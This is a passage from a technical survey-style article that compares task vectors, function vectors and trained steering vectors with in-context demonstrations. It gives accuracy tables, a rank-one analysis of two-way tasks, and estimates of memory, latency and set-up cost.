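Someone using a trained vector might still want to add a demonstration or two, for instance to cover an unusual case. Ding and colleagues tested this with vectors trained on prompts with demonstrations, prompts without them, or both. On the text tasks, averaged over three models, vectors trained only without demonstrations scored 91.5% when the prompt had no demonstration and 88.9% when it had one. Vectors trained only with demonstrations scored 79.7% with none and 92.1% with one. Training on both gave 92.1% without a demonstration and 92.2% with one.

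The effect on captioning can be far larger. These are CIDEr scores on 1,000 COCO images, and the "mismatched" column has four demonstrations with the wrong captions:

| Method | LLaVA, none | LLaVA, one | LLaVA, eight | Idefics2, none | Idefics2, one | Idefics2, four | Idefics2, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MimIC | 134.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 140.4 | 139.3 | 137.3 | 94.5 |
| HiFICL | 138.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 137.7 | 114.6 | 66.5 | 21.4 |
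| STAVE, trained without demonstrations | 135.2 | 11.3 | 25.5 | 141.5 | 141.8 | 142.4 | 138.1 |
| STAVE, trained on both | 138.8 | 133.9 | 134.4 | 141.8 | 141.1 | 142.5 | 142.1 |

With MimIC or HiFICL, adding a single demonstration to the prompt almost completely destroys LLaVA's ability to write captions. The likely cause is that both methods train only on prompts without demonstrations, since STAVE's vectors also fail in LLaVA when trained that way. The effect also depends on the model. In Idefics2, MimIC and the STAVE vectors trained without demonstrations still perform well when the prompt contains correct demonstrations, but HiFICL is erratic, scoring 66.5 with four demonstrations and 136.0 with eight.

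This failure doesn't affect anyone who removes all demonstrations. On prompts without demonstrations, training on prompts both with and without them, instead of only those without, raised scores by about 0.1 points on VQAv2 in each model, half a point on the text tasks, and 0.4 CIDEr in Idefics2 and 2.0 in LLaVA.

### What each vector contributes

LLaVA scores only 27.7% on VQAv2 without demonstrations, mainly because its output is in the wrong form. On a sample of 1,585 questions, its most probable next token was a chat-formatting marker 99.1% of the time. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of question from LLaVA's activations with 99.2% accuracy.

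Ding and colleagues separated the two vectors' roles by adding them to Idefics2 one at a time. The context vector alone increased how often the correct answer ranked first among the task's possible answers, by 10 percentage points on VQAv2 and 14 on OK-VQA. The model still rarely gave that answer, because a token that wasn't an answer usually ranked higher. The readout vector alone made the model give an answer. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect on SST-2, where a learned vector raised both sentiment labels.

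The context vector improves the choice between answers. On yes/no questions whose correct answer was "no", Idefics2 wrongly answered "yes" 45% of the time with the readout vector alone and 26% with both vectors. Its accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" stayed near 80%, so the context vector did more than make "no" more likely on every question. To test whether the improvement came from the image, the researchers replaced it with an image from another question. This raised the loss on the original answer more when the context vector was present, which indicates that the vector makes the model rely more on the image.

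## Where vectors and demonstrations differ in robustness and in what they can express

A model's answers can depend on which demonstrations the prompt contains, their layout and their order. Order matters because each demonstration's activations depend on the demonstrations before it, so swapping the first two changes the activations of both. In the Rutgers group's test, ICL's performance dropped by about 7% with the least favourable of 20 sets of demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations doesn't always help either, and performance in visual question answering fell between eight and 32.

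An extracted vector comes from a run on the same kind of prompt, so it shares some of this sensitivity. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Dong, Jiang and colleagues, predicts how much each demonstration contributes to a task vector, with later ones contributing more. To check this, Dong and colleagues changed one demonstration at a time in a real model's prompt and measured how far the extracted vector moved. The changes closely followed the predicted trend.

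Suppose four demonstrations have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in order. Three of them contribute 1 to the part of the vector that represents the task, and a misleading one contributes −1. The weighted total is 0.8 if the misleading demonstration comes first and 0.2 if it comes last, so reordering the same demonstrations can cut the task part of the vector to a quarter.

Averaging several state vectors makes the results vary less, and I2CL doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations. A vector trained on labelled answers has no demonstrations to order, though it still depends on the training examples.

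### Settings that a prompt does not need

Using a vector also requires choosing where to inject it and how strongly. For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues tried eight strengths between 0.5 and 64 and eight numbers of attention heads between 2 and 1,024, at every layer. In a model with 32 layers, that is 2,048 combinations per task. No combination worked for every model and task. A certain range of strengths worked best for most models, but this range differed between models and, to a lesser extent, between tasks. The best layer varied widely across both models and tasks.

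The only setting for a task vector is the layer. Accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average over all layers, so a poor choice of layer can greatly reduce it. Hendel and colleagues had found that accuracy depended on the layer in a similar way in models of different sizes. However, their curves average over all 18 tasks and cover three model families, which may have hidden the differences that appeared in the larger test.

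The number of heads a function vector needs depends on the model and the task, and it can be larger than the first experiments suggested. GPT-J needed only about ten heads, but on country capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation into English worked with few heads, while translation from English worked better with 64 or 128.

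Prompts can also be arranged in many ways, since eight demonstrations have 40,320 possible orders. But a bad choice seems to hurt accuracy less with demonstrations than with vectors. ICL kept most of its accuracy with the worst set of demonstrations in the Rutgers test, whereas extracted vectors became nearly useless when Yang, Cho and colleagues injected them into the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

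### Vectors that work on average and fail on single queries

A vector's effect also depends on the texts used to make it. Brumley and colleagues found that the accuracy of in-context vectors on capitalization depended on the layout of the text pairs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for making vectors that change a model's behaviour. All seven produced vectors that had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best. But the vectors often pointed in different directions, and their effects varied greatly between queries. On many queries, a vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

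Braun and colleagues also found that a vector works better when the activation differences behind it point in similar directions. To see why, suppose two text pairs give the differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, and their mean, $(3, 0)$, is close to both. The differences $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have a cosine similarity of −0.8, and their mean, $(1, 0)$, is a poor substitute for either. For a query that needs a change of $(-1, 3)$, this mean would even shift the first coordinate in the wrong direction. Users can check the cosine similarity of the differences before applying a vector.

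A vector may also stop working when the prompt changes. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that vectors often generalised well to new prompts, but for several concepts they failed after even reasonable changes in wording. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews such findings and names inconsistent effects and unreliable generalisation as the main obstacles to practical use. These studies concern behaviour rather than tasks with one right answer, so their results apply more directly to in-context vectors than to task vectors.

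Some trained vectors fail almost completely when a user puts a demonstration back into the prompt, as happened in captioning tests with LLaVA.

### A task vector as one blended demonstration

Better settings can't help if the vector can't represent the task. Dong and colleagues conjecture that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. If so, it should fail on tasks that need more than one example to define them.

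The conjecture comes from a simplified transformer without the softmax. Its task is to predict $y = Wx$, where $W$ is a random matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. Each demonstration takes up three tokens: the input $x_i$, a blank token that stands for the arrow, and the output $y_i$. Dong and colleagues prove that training has a possible end point at which the first layer writes a blend of the demonstrations into each arrow:

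$$\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

The arrow's activation contains both $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, each multiplied by a constant. Injecting this activation into a prompt that contains only a query gives the model exactly one input-output pair to work with.

In this simplified setting, the best single attention layer estimates $W$ by adding up one outer product per demonstration. With all the demonstrations, and with a single injected vector, the estimates are proportional to

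$$\sum_i y_i x_i^\top \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar y\,\bar x^\top$$

The second matrix has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of the same vector, $\bar y$. The first can have a higher rank because it sums several different outer products.

The proof shows that such an end point exists if the weights are restricted to a certain form, but it does not show that training always reaches it. In experiments on small models, the trained weights closely matched the predicted structure. An injected task vector also performed about as well as one real demonstration, as conjectured.

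In the same paper, the small models predicted no better with arrow tokens in their prompts than without them, so the blends did not help them with the task. A further proof shows that blends become useful if training randomly removes tokens, because they serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. Developers don't always train large language models this way, but Dong and colleagues suggest that other disturbances during training have a similar effect.

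### A two-way mapping worked out

Changing "a" to "A" is a one-way mapping. A two-way version also changes "A" to "a", so the model has to swap the case of any letter it receives. A prompt for this task might contain "a → A", "B → b" and "c → C", followed by "D →". Every query has one correct answer, but a single demonstration shows only one direction of the mapping.

To see the problem in numbers, represent "a" by $(1, 0)$ and "A" by $(0, 1)$. The outer products for "a → A" and "A → a" add up to a matrix that swaps the two numbers:

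$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, as required.

Now blend the two demonstrations in equal parts before taking the outer product. The blended input is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and so is the blended output. The resulting matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

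It maps both "a" and "A" to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, which favours neither case. The result keeps the right letter but loses the information about which way to convert its case.

Unequal weights don't solve the problem. A rank-one matrix has the form $W = uv^\top$, so $Wx$ and $Wy$ are both multiples of $u$. If $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, then $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap $x$ and $y$ only if they are identical or opposites.

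### Two-way tasks in Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction by combining ordinary tasks with their reverses. They used ten demonstrations and measured the accuracy of ICL and of the task vector in each direction, then on the two-way task:

| Task | ICL, forward | Vector, forward | ICL, reverse | Vector, reverse | ICL, two-way | Vector, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
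| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present to past perfect | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

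On one-way tasks, the vector scores about 5 points lower than ICL on average in the forward direction and 9 points lower in the reverse direction. On two-way tasks, it scores 27 points lower. With letters, the model usually produces the right letter but can't determine which case to use, as in the worked example.

The averages fit this explanation. If the model guessed the direction and then carried it out as accurately as it does with a one-way vector, its expected accuracy would be half the average one-way accuracy, or 42%. The measured average is also 42%, although individual tasks differ from the estimate by up to 14 points. A model that always chose the same direction would have about the same average, so we can't tell from these averages whether the model guesses or always chooses one direction.

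ICL also does poorly on some of these tasks. Its accuracy is only slightly above one half on swapping present and past forms, or English and French. The comparison is clearest for letter case, where ICL makes no errors and the vector gets barely more than half right.

The vector scored close to ICL on two tasks that work in both directions, with 0.98 against 1.00 on copying a letter and 0.73 against 0.83 on antonyms. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two exceptions in the proof, where $x$ and $y$ are identical or exact opposites.

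### How far the rank-one argument reaches

Taken literally, the argument also rules out translation, which a vector can do. A rank-one matrix maps every input to a multiple of the same output vector, so it can't translate "hello" and "cat" into unrelated French words. Yet the English-to-French vector was as accurate as ICL. The model must already know the translations, and the vector selects that ability.

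The results better fit a looser version of the claim, in which a single vector can select one rule the model already knows but may be unable to select a rule that depends on the query. This would explain why copying and antonyms are exceptions, since each is one familiar rule that works in both directions. The model seems unlikely to represent "happy" and "sad" as exact opposites, and this explanation doesn't require it to.

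Evidence from inside the models also supports a blend, but does not show that the blend limits the model to rank one. Dong and colleagues traced which attention links had the largest effect on the loss. At layer 12, the last arrow drew broadly on all the demonstrated answers, and the best layer for injecting the task vector was layer 13.

In a separate test on Llama-13B, they also measured accuracy with different numbers of real demonstrations. This makes it possible to estimate how many demonstrations a task vector is worth. The vector again came from ten demonstrations, and the figures are percentages:

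| Group of tasks | Neither | Vector alone | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.9 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 78.8 | 84.8 |
| Letters and lists | 15.6 | 86.2 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Translation | 7.0 | 73.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Word forms | 12.4 | 85.2 | 56.2 | 76.8 | 88.9 |
| Two-way | 8.3 | 50.7 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 67.2 |

On average, the vector performs about as well as two demonstrations. It matches one demonstration on knowledge tasks and exceeds two on word forms. A blend of ten examples can evidently be clearer than a single example, so the vector can act like one demonstration and still outperform a typical one. Neither the vector nor a single real demonstration can show both directions of a two-way task, and the vector gains little over one demonstration on these tasks. Adding more real demonstrations keeps raising accuracy there.

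These failures all involve vectors extracted from demonstrations. They don't establish what a vector trained on labelled answers could do on two-way tasks, because a trained vector need not be a blend of anything. But the same vector would still be added for every query, so only the model's later layers could produce opposite conversions for different queries.

### When a task vector forms at all

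A model may also learn from demonstrations without forming a compact task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied this in small models trained from scratch. (A different group developed learned task vectors.) Their main model had three layers and 64-dimensional activations. It learned to predict the outputs of random linear functions from up to 63 examples.

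These models did form task vectors. Their mean squared error was about 0.25 with an extracted vector and no examples, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The error was lower still with examples in the prompt. But the vectors appeared only with one prompt format, in which the prompt began with a special token and each answer directly followed its input. When the researchers put an arrow token between input and answer, as Hendel and colleagues had, they found no sign of a task vector.

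This seems to conflict with the theory of Dong and colleagues, in which task vectors form at the arrow tokens. But their theoretical model has information about each token's position and mostly lets tokens draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, while the trained models had no position information and let tokens draw only on earlier ones. Yang, Lin and colleagues suspect that large language models collect task information at the arrow because they have learned what an arrow means, whereas the arrow has no meaning in a model trained only on numbers. Another possible reason is that blends don't improve predictions in the simplified model, as found earlier, so training would not favor them.

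Yang, Lin and colleagues varied the number of layers from three to eight and the number of inputs to the linear function from four to nine. Vectors were strongest and most stable in shallower models and with fewer inputs. Deeper models seemed to spread the task information over several layers. Vectors were clearest around the prompt length where further examples stopped improving ICL, and tended to disperse in longer prompts. Adding demonstrations to a long prompt may therefore weaken the vector extracted from it, even if the extra demonstrations don't harm ICL.

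To get stronger vectors, the researchers added a training loss for answering with a task vector and no examples, alongside the usual loss for predicting answers from examples. This also fixes in advance the layer where the vector forms, so nobody has to search for the best one. They report that the vector then came close to the accuracy of ICL with many examples, that ICL itself stayed about as accurate as before, and that the models became more robust. The method requires control over the model's training, so it can't be used to extract a vector from a finished model.

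### Demonstrations that change how the model uses the query

A task vector replaces the activation at the last token, but demonstrations can alter the activations of every token that follows them. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) measured such a change in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, using a puzzle about unseen maps. Each map is a grid, such as four by four, with a fruit on every square. The model sees only a list of the fruits along a random walk between neighbouring squares. A few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", then show a move of two squares in one direction, and the model must make the same move from a new fruit.

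Each demonstration is a complete puzzle with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits are in different places in each one, so the model can't copy the answer. Demonstrations improved accuracy in all nine models tested, six open and three closed, and even demonstrations on grids of a different shape helped. Accuracy was much lower when the demonstrations lacked walks, lacked pairs, or had random fruits in place of the answers.

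A simple readout could recover which squares were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not seem to improve the model's map of the grid. But with demonstrations, the information lay in different directions in the activations. At the last layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, a readout trained and tested with 16 demonstrations scored 0.74 on a four-by-four grid, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A readout trained without demonstrations and tested with 16 scored only 0.66.

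Matsutani and colleagues call the average change at the fruit tokens of the query's walk the "shot vector". In Qwen3-4B-Base, it was nearly at right angles to the task vector, which they took from the token just before the answer. This shows that the two vectors are different, but the angle is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two random directions in the model's 2,560-dimensional activation space are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. The vectors also come from different tokens, and the shot vector is a difference between two runs, while the task vector is a whole activation.

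The stronger evidence comes from erasing the map information. For three models and five kinds of grid, the researchers compared the damage this caused with that from erasing random directions of the same size. In all 15 combinations, erasing the map did more harm relative to erasing random directions with 16 demonstrations than with none, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. So demonstrations seem to make the model rely more on information it had already computed from the query.

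Demonstrations also help in other ways. On the four-by-four grids, the example pairs and the query rule out 13 of the 16 fruits, and much of the improvement came from choosing among the remaining three. But accuracy within those three also rose above one third, so elimination can't explain all of the improvement. GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed OpenAI model, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations and reasoning turned off, and did clearly worse when the researchers shuffled the query's walk. So even a recent model can gain a good deal from demonstrations on an unfamiliar task.

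A task vector injected at the last token leaves the fruit tokens as they are without demonstrations, so it can't reproduce this change. Methods that alter every token of the query, such as I2CL and STAVE, could in principle reproduce it. A fixed vector might still be too simple for the map puzzle, because the useful change may depend on the particular walk.

### Differences between models

The broader test by Da Silva and colleagues shows how misleading results on a few models can be. These are the shares of combinations of model and word task that reached various fractions of the accuracy of ICL with five demonstrations:

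| Vector | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after the search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even after the full search, function vectors fell short of half of ICL accuracy in almost a quarter of the combinations. The comparison also favors the vectors. The researchers report the maximum over many settings, and because function vectors were tested on only 50 words per task, some of those maxima are probably due to luck. ICL would also have done slightly better with the ten demonstrations used to make the function vectors.

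The researchers could not find out why models differ so much. They compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, type of attention, context length and several other design features, but none explained which models responded well. The models also differed in training data and procedures, so the comparison can't isolate any single cause. Further training base models to follow instructions improved function vectors on average, particularly where the base model had done badly, but made task vectors worse.

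*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found instead that the success of behaviour vectors depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. Both findings may be right, because that study tested vectors for behavioural traits, and the task also mattered in the broader test. For example, function vectors worked poorly in many models for translation from English.

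This variation matters most to someone who replaces one model with another. Demonstrations are text, so they can go into the new model's prompt unchanged, though they may help less than before. A vector is specific to the activations of the model that produced it, so the user has to make a new one and search again for the layer and strength, and there may be no setting that works.

### Several vectors, or changes that depend on the query

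If one vector carries only one blended demonstration, several vectors might carry more. In the simplified model of Dong and colleagues, the best blends at different arrows are all distinct, so together they contain information that no single one has. This led to their variant that replaces the activation at every arrow in a prompt with demonstrations. On two-way tasks in Llama-13B, it compares as follows with replacing only the last arrow:

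| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors add between one and two points. This agrees with the theory, but the improvement is small next to the gain from real demonstrations. The method also needs those demonstrations in the prompt, so the tests don't show that several vectors can solve two-way tasks on their own. Vectors at several positions can do much more in other settings, as the trained vectors at the last five tokens did in Qwen2.5-32B.

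Another solution is to make the intervention depend on the query. A fixed vector $v$ changes every activation by the same amount, whereas a weight change $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W h$, which depends on the activation $h$. In the letter example, the matrix that swaps "a" and "A" is the sum of two outer products, so a rank-two weight change could represent it. Kwon and colleagues' method also adapts to the query by computing a new vector each time, and it beat the fixed state vector in their tests.

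Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, describe the limit of a fixed vector as an information bottleneck, because one small representation has to encode many distinctions in behaviour. Their method trains low-rank additions to the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and outputs in each attention layer. If these additions change the query of token $i$ by $\Delta q_i$ and the key of token $j$ by $\Delta k_j$, the attention score between the two tokens changes by

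$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

Every term depends on the tokens involved, so the trained weights can stay fixed while their effect varies with the text. The softmax and later layers add further variation to the overall effect, although each addition can act directly in only a few directions.

Jafari and colleagues trained MetaSteer's additions once per model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for many concepts, then tested them on new concepts. On AxBench, which scores whether an answer expresses a requested concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, MetaSteer beat prompting on all six models. Its combined score was 1.62 in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.97 for prompting, but in Qwen3-4B the difference was only 1.59 to 1.53. MetaSteer also beat the strongest alternative on a test of answering in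 a requested language, and the two scored about the same on a test of personality traits.

These benchmarks measure whether a model adopts a style, language or trait, and none tests whether it can learn a new mapping from examples. MetaSteer also uses one set of additions for all the concepts, so the input still has to specify which concept the user wants. Its results are evidence that text-dependent changes can work across many behaviours. A separate test would be needed to show whether it could replace the demonstrations of a two-way task, or the complete puzzles that helped with the fruit maps.

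## Memory, speed and set-up cost

A vector that is about as accurate as the demonstrations it replaces is only worth using if it saves memory or time. The memory savings are easy to calculate, but the time savings depend on how the software handles the demonstrations. Nearly every vector also takes some work to set up before the first query.

### What has to be stored

The key-value cache for a set of demonstrations contains one key and one value for each token at each layer. Suppose the model has $L$ layers and activations of $D$ numbers, and the demonstrations have $M$ tokens. *Implicit In-context Learning* gives the size of the cache as $2MDL$ numbers, compared with $2DL$ for I2CL, $DL$ for an in-context vector and $D$ for a task vector. Here are the sizes for $L = 32$, $D = 4{,}096$ and $M = 1{,}000$, with two bytes per number:

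| What is stored | Formula | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache of the demonstrations | $2MDL$ | 262,144,000 | 524 MB |
| The same cache compressed tenfold | $2(M/10)DL$ | 26,214,400 | 52 MB |
| I2CL | $2DL$ | 262,144 | 524 KB |
| In-context vector | $DL$ | 131,072 | 262 KB |
| State vector from 14 layers | $14D$ | 57,344 | 115 KB |
| STAVE's two input vectors | $2D$ | 8,192 | 16 KB |
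| Task vector | $D$ | 4,096 | 8 KB |

I2CL uses as much memory as the cache of a single token, plus 128 coefficients, regardless of how many demonstrations it averages.

In many newer models, several attention heads share keys and values, which makes the cache smaller. Ding and colleagues give a more general formula, $2LMh_{\mathrm{kv}}d_h$, where $h_{\mathrm{kv}}$ is the number of separate key-value heads per layer and $d_h$ is the size of each. This gives the 524 MB in the table for 32 heads of 128 numbers, and 131 MB for eight heads of the same size.

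For a single task, even the full cache is small next to the model. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 GB, so the cache adds about 4%. The difference matters more when one model serves many tasks. Caches for 1,000 tasks would need 524 GB, while 1,000 pairs of STAVE vectors would need 16 MB.

### Measured time and memory

Ding and colleagues timed the multimodal model Idefics2-8B as it answered questions about images, one at a time, on one H200 GPU. Time to first token includes processing the whole prompt. The next column gives the average time for each later token of the answer.

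| Method | Prompt tokens | Time to first token (ms) | Time per token (ms) | 20-token answer (ms) | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 128 | 98 | 23.9 | 560 | 16.5 |
| STAVE | 128 | 98 | 23.9 | 560 | 16.5 |
| 8 demonstrations | 1,026 | 1,430 | 24.0 | 2,021 | 29.8 |
| 16 demonstrations | 1,922 | 2,854 | 24.4 | 3,605 | 43.0 |
| 32 demonstrations | 3,717 | 5,877 | 26.1 | 6,933 | 68.7 |
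| LIVE | 128 | 101 | 27.4 | 629 | 16.5 |
| MimIC | 128 | 106 | 31.6 | 713 | 16.5 |
| HiFICL | 128 | 108 | 34.3 | 767 | 16.5 |
| LoRA | 128 | 116 | 33.6 | 763 | 16.5 |

The times in the first two rows are identical because the researchers averaged the two measurements, which differed by less than 1%. Each demonstration adds about 112 tokens to the prompt and 167 to 181 ms to the time to first token. With 32 demonstrations, the model takes 60 times as long to begin its answer.

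This ratio depends on the set-up. In a second test, on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, the time to first token with 16 demonstrations was 8 to 13 times that of STAVE, compared with 29 times in the table. The second test used different datasets and followed one candidate answer at a time instead of three. Qwen-VL ran out of memory with 32 demonstrations. The software had to sort the prompt's tokens into groups before adding the vectors, which took 4 to 14 ms per query.

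The methods that act inside every layer add little to the time to first token, but they slow down every later token. LIVE, MimIC, HiFICL and LoRA all take longer per token than the unmodified model with 32 demonstrations in its prompt. Part of this delay may come from how the software applies them. LoRA, for example, ran here as separate branches beside the weight matrices. Merging its additions into the matrices would remove its delay, but that copy of the model would then be set up for only one task.

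*Implicit In-context Learning* reports that I2CL runs at zero-shot speed in Llama-2-7B, though only on classification tasks with short answers. LIVE, which also acts at every layer, made Idefics2 about 15% slower per token, so I2CL might cause a similar slowdown on long answers.

### What a reused cache saves

The times for demonstrations in the table include processing the demonstrations again for every query. Ding and colleagues drew new demonstrations for each query in their accuracy tests, so there was nothing to reuse. But if the demonstrations are fixed, the model can process them once and reuse the key-value cache. Several companies that sell access to language models offer this as "prompt caching".

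Reusing the cache requires the demonstrations to come at the start of the prompt and stay exactly the same. Each token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it, so changing the first demonstration invalidates the whole cache, while changing the last one affects only the end. Selecting the most similar demonstrations for each query therefore mostly rules out reuse.

Judging by the Idefics2 measurements, a reused cache would probably remove most of the 5.8 seconds that 32 demonstrations add to the time to first token. The delay on later tokens gives an idea of how much time would be left to save. By then the demonstrations' keys and values are already in memory, and the only remaining delay comes from each new token attending to them. This added 2.2 ms per token with 32 demonstrations, or 44 ms for a 20-token answer, and 0.1 ms per token with eight, which is too little to measure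 reliably. The query's own tokens would also have to attend to the stored demonstrations, but there are few of them.

Reusing the cache would probably remove most of the extra memory too. Going from no demonstrations to 32 raised peak memory by 52 GiB. Even if every attention head had its own keys and values, the cache for 3,717 tokens would take up only 1.8 GiB, or 5.4 GiB with a separate copy for each of the three candidate answers. The rest must be mostly temporary memory for processing the demonstrations and their images, which the model would then need only once.

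A reused cache still has some drawbacks that a vector avoids. Someone has to store the cache, and if the provider deletes it between queries, the model must process the demonstrations again. The cached demonstrations also take up space in the model's context window. The Rutgers group had to leave AG News and DBPedia out of their tests of GPT2-XL because its window was too short.

### Smaller caches

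A compressed cache is a compromise between storing every token and storing a few vectors. The label-anchor method keeps only the keys and values of the labels and formatting tokens, such as "Sentiment:". AutoCompressors, ICAE and CEPE use models trained in advance to compress long texts. *Implicit In-context Learning* compared all four on the nine classification tasks it used for I2CL:

| Method | Average accuracy |
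|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 58.1 |
| AutoCompressors | 63.9 |
| CEPE | 64.1 |
| ICAE | 64.8 |
| Label anchors | 68.3 |
| I2CL | 75.1 |
| ICL with all demonstrations | 76.4 |

The compressed caches recovered between a third and just over half of the benefit of demonstrations. The Rutgers group acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the three trained compressors, which were designed for much longer texts. The compressors also need no training for a new task, whereas I2CL has to learn its coefficients.

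Prefix tuning and HiFICL train the cache itself. HiFICL's trained keys and values would take about 4.5 MB at two bytes per number. That is far less than the cache of 1,000 real tokens, but more than 200 times the size of STAVE's two vectors.

### What it takes to set up a vector

Demonstrations need almost no preparation, but vectors differ widely in how much they need:

| Method | Labelled examples | Work before the first query |
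|---|---|---|
| ICL | The demonstrations | None, or one run to fill the cache |
| Task vector | The demonstrations and 32 more | One run to extract the vector, then tests to choose the layer |
| I2CL | The demonstrations | One run per demonstration, then 100 rounds of training on them |
| Learned task vector | Up to 1,000 | Up to ten rounds of 100 training examples, plus validation |
| STAVE on image tasks | 1,000 | Five rounds of 1,000 training examples, each in two prompts |

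The Rutgers group's tests used 32 additional examples for the task vector. Trying each example at each of 32 layers takes 1,024 short runs, so choosing the layer requires far more computation than extracting the vector.

Searching over more settings multiplies the work. Da Silva and colleagues tried 2,048 combinations of settings for a function vector. With 50 test words, that takes about 100,000 runs per task and model. For in-context vectors, the Rutgers group tried five strengths from 0.0001 to 1 on each task, then searched more finely between 0.01 and 0.1. The best strength was 0.01 or 0.02 on seven of the nine tasks, so a default value would have saved most of this work.

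I2CL avoids such a search because it learns its strengths, which took one to two minutes on a single A100 GPU. More demonstrations make this calibration slower. In the Rutgers group's tests, however, I2CL overtook ICL with a modest number of demonstrations and could use hundreds or even thousands without losing accuracy, whereas ICL stopped improving at around five per class.

Training a learned task vector is also quick. On SST-2 with Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues measured 0.049 seconds per training example on an H200, so the maximum of 1,000 examples would take 49 seconds, not counting validation. However, training used a peak of 43.6 GB of memory, compared with 16.4 GB for using the finished vector, so a GPU that can run the model may have too little memory to train a vector for it. The vector in this test was at the first layer, so the gradients had to pass back through the whole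 model. A vector at a later layer should need less memory to train.

### How many queries pay for the set-up

If setting up a vector takes time $T$, and a query takes $t_{\text{demos}}$ with demonstrations and $t_{\text{vector}}$ with the vector, the vector has paid for itself after

$$n = \frac{T}{t_{\text{demos}} - t_{\text{vector}}}$$

queries. In the Idefics2 measurements, STAVE reaches the first token 1.33 seconds sooner than eight demonstrations do. Each minute of training therefore takes 45 queries to recover. Against 32 demonstrations, the saving is 5.78 seconds and each minute takes about 10 queries.

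Counting tokens gives a rough estimate of training compute that does not depend on the GPU. I2CL trains for 100 rounds on its own demonstrations, so if they contain $M$ tokens, it processes roughly $100M$ tokens. Each training step also has a backward pass, which takes about as much computation as the forward pass when the model's weights are fixed, bringing the total to the equivalent of about $200M$ tokens. Every later query avoids processing the $M$ demonstration tokens, so I2CL breaks even after about 200 queries, however long the demonstrations are. Breaking even in seconds may take more queries, because GPUs are less efficient at processing many short prompts. For instance, if leaving out the demonstrations saved 0.1 seconds per query, it would take 600 to 1,200 queries to recover one to two minutes of calibration.

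STAVE needs more queries because it trains on more examples. Five rounds of 1,000 examples make 5,000 training examples. If one of the two prompts for each example has eight demonstrations, the prompts have 1,026 and 128 tokens, and each later query saves 898. With the backward pass included, the break-even point is

$$n \approx \frac{5{,}000 \times 2 \times (1{,}026 + 128)}{898} \approx 13{,}000$$

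With one demonstration in the longer prompt, the same calculation gives about 4,100 queries. This lower-compute version may be almost as good, since the number of demonstrations used in training changed Idefics2's accuracy on VQAv2 by at most 0.4 points. Neither figure accounts for trying different learning rates.
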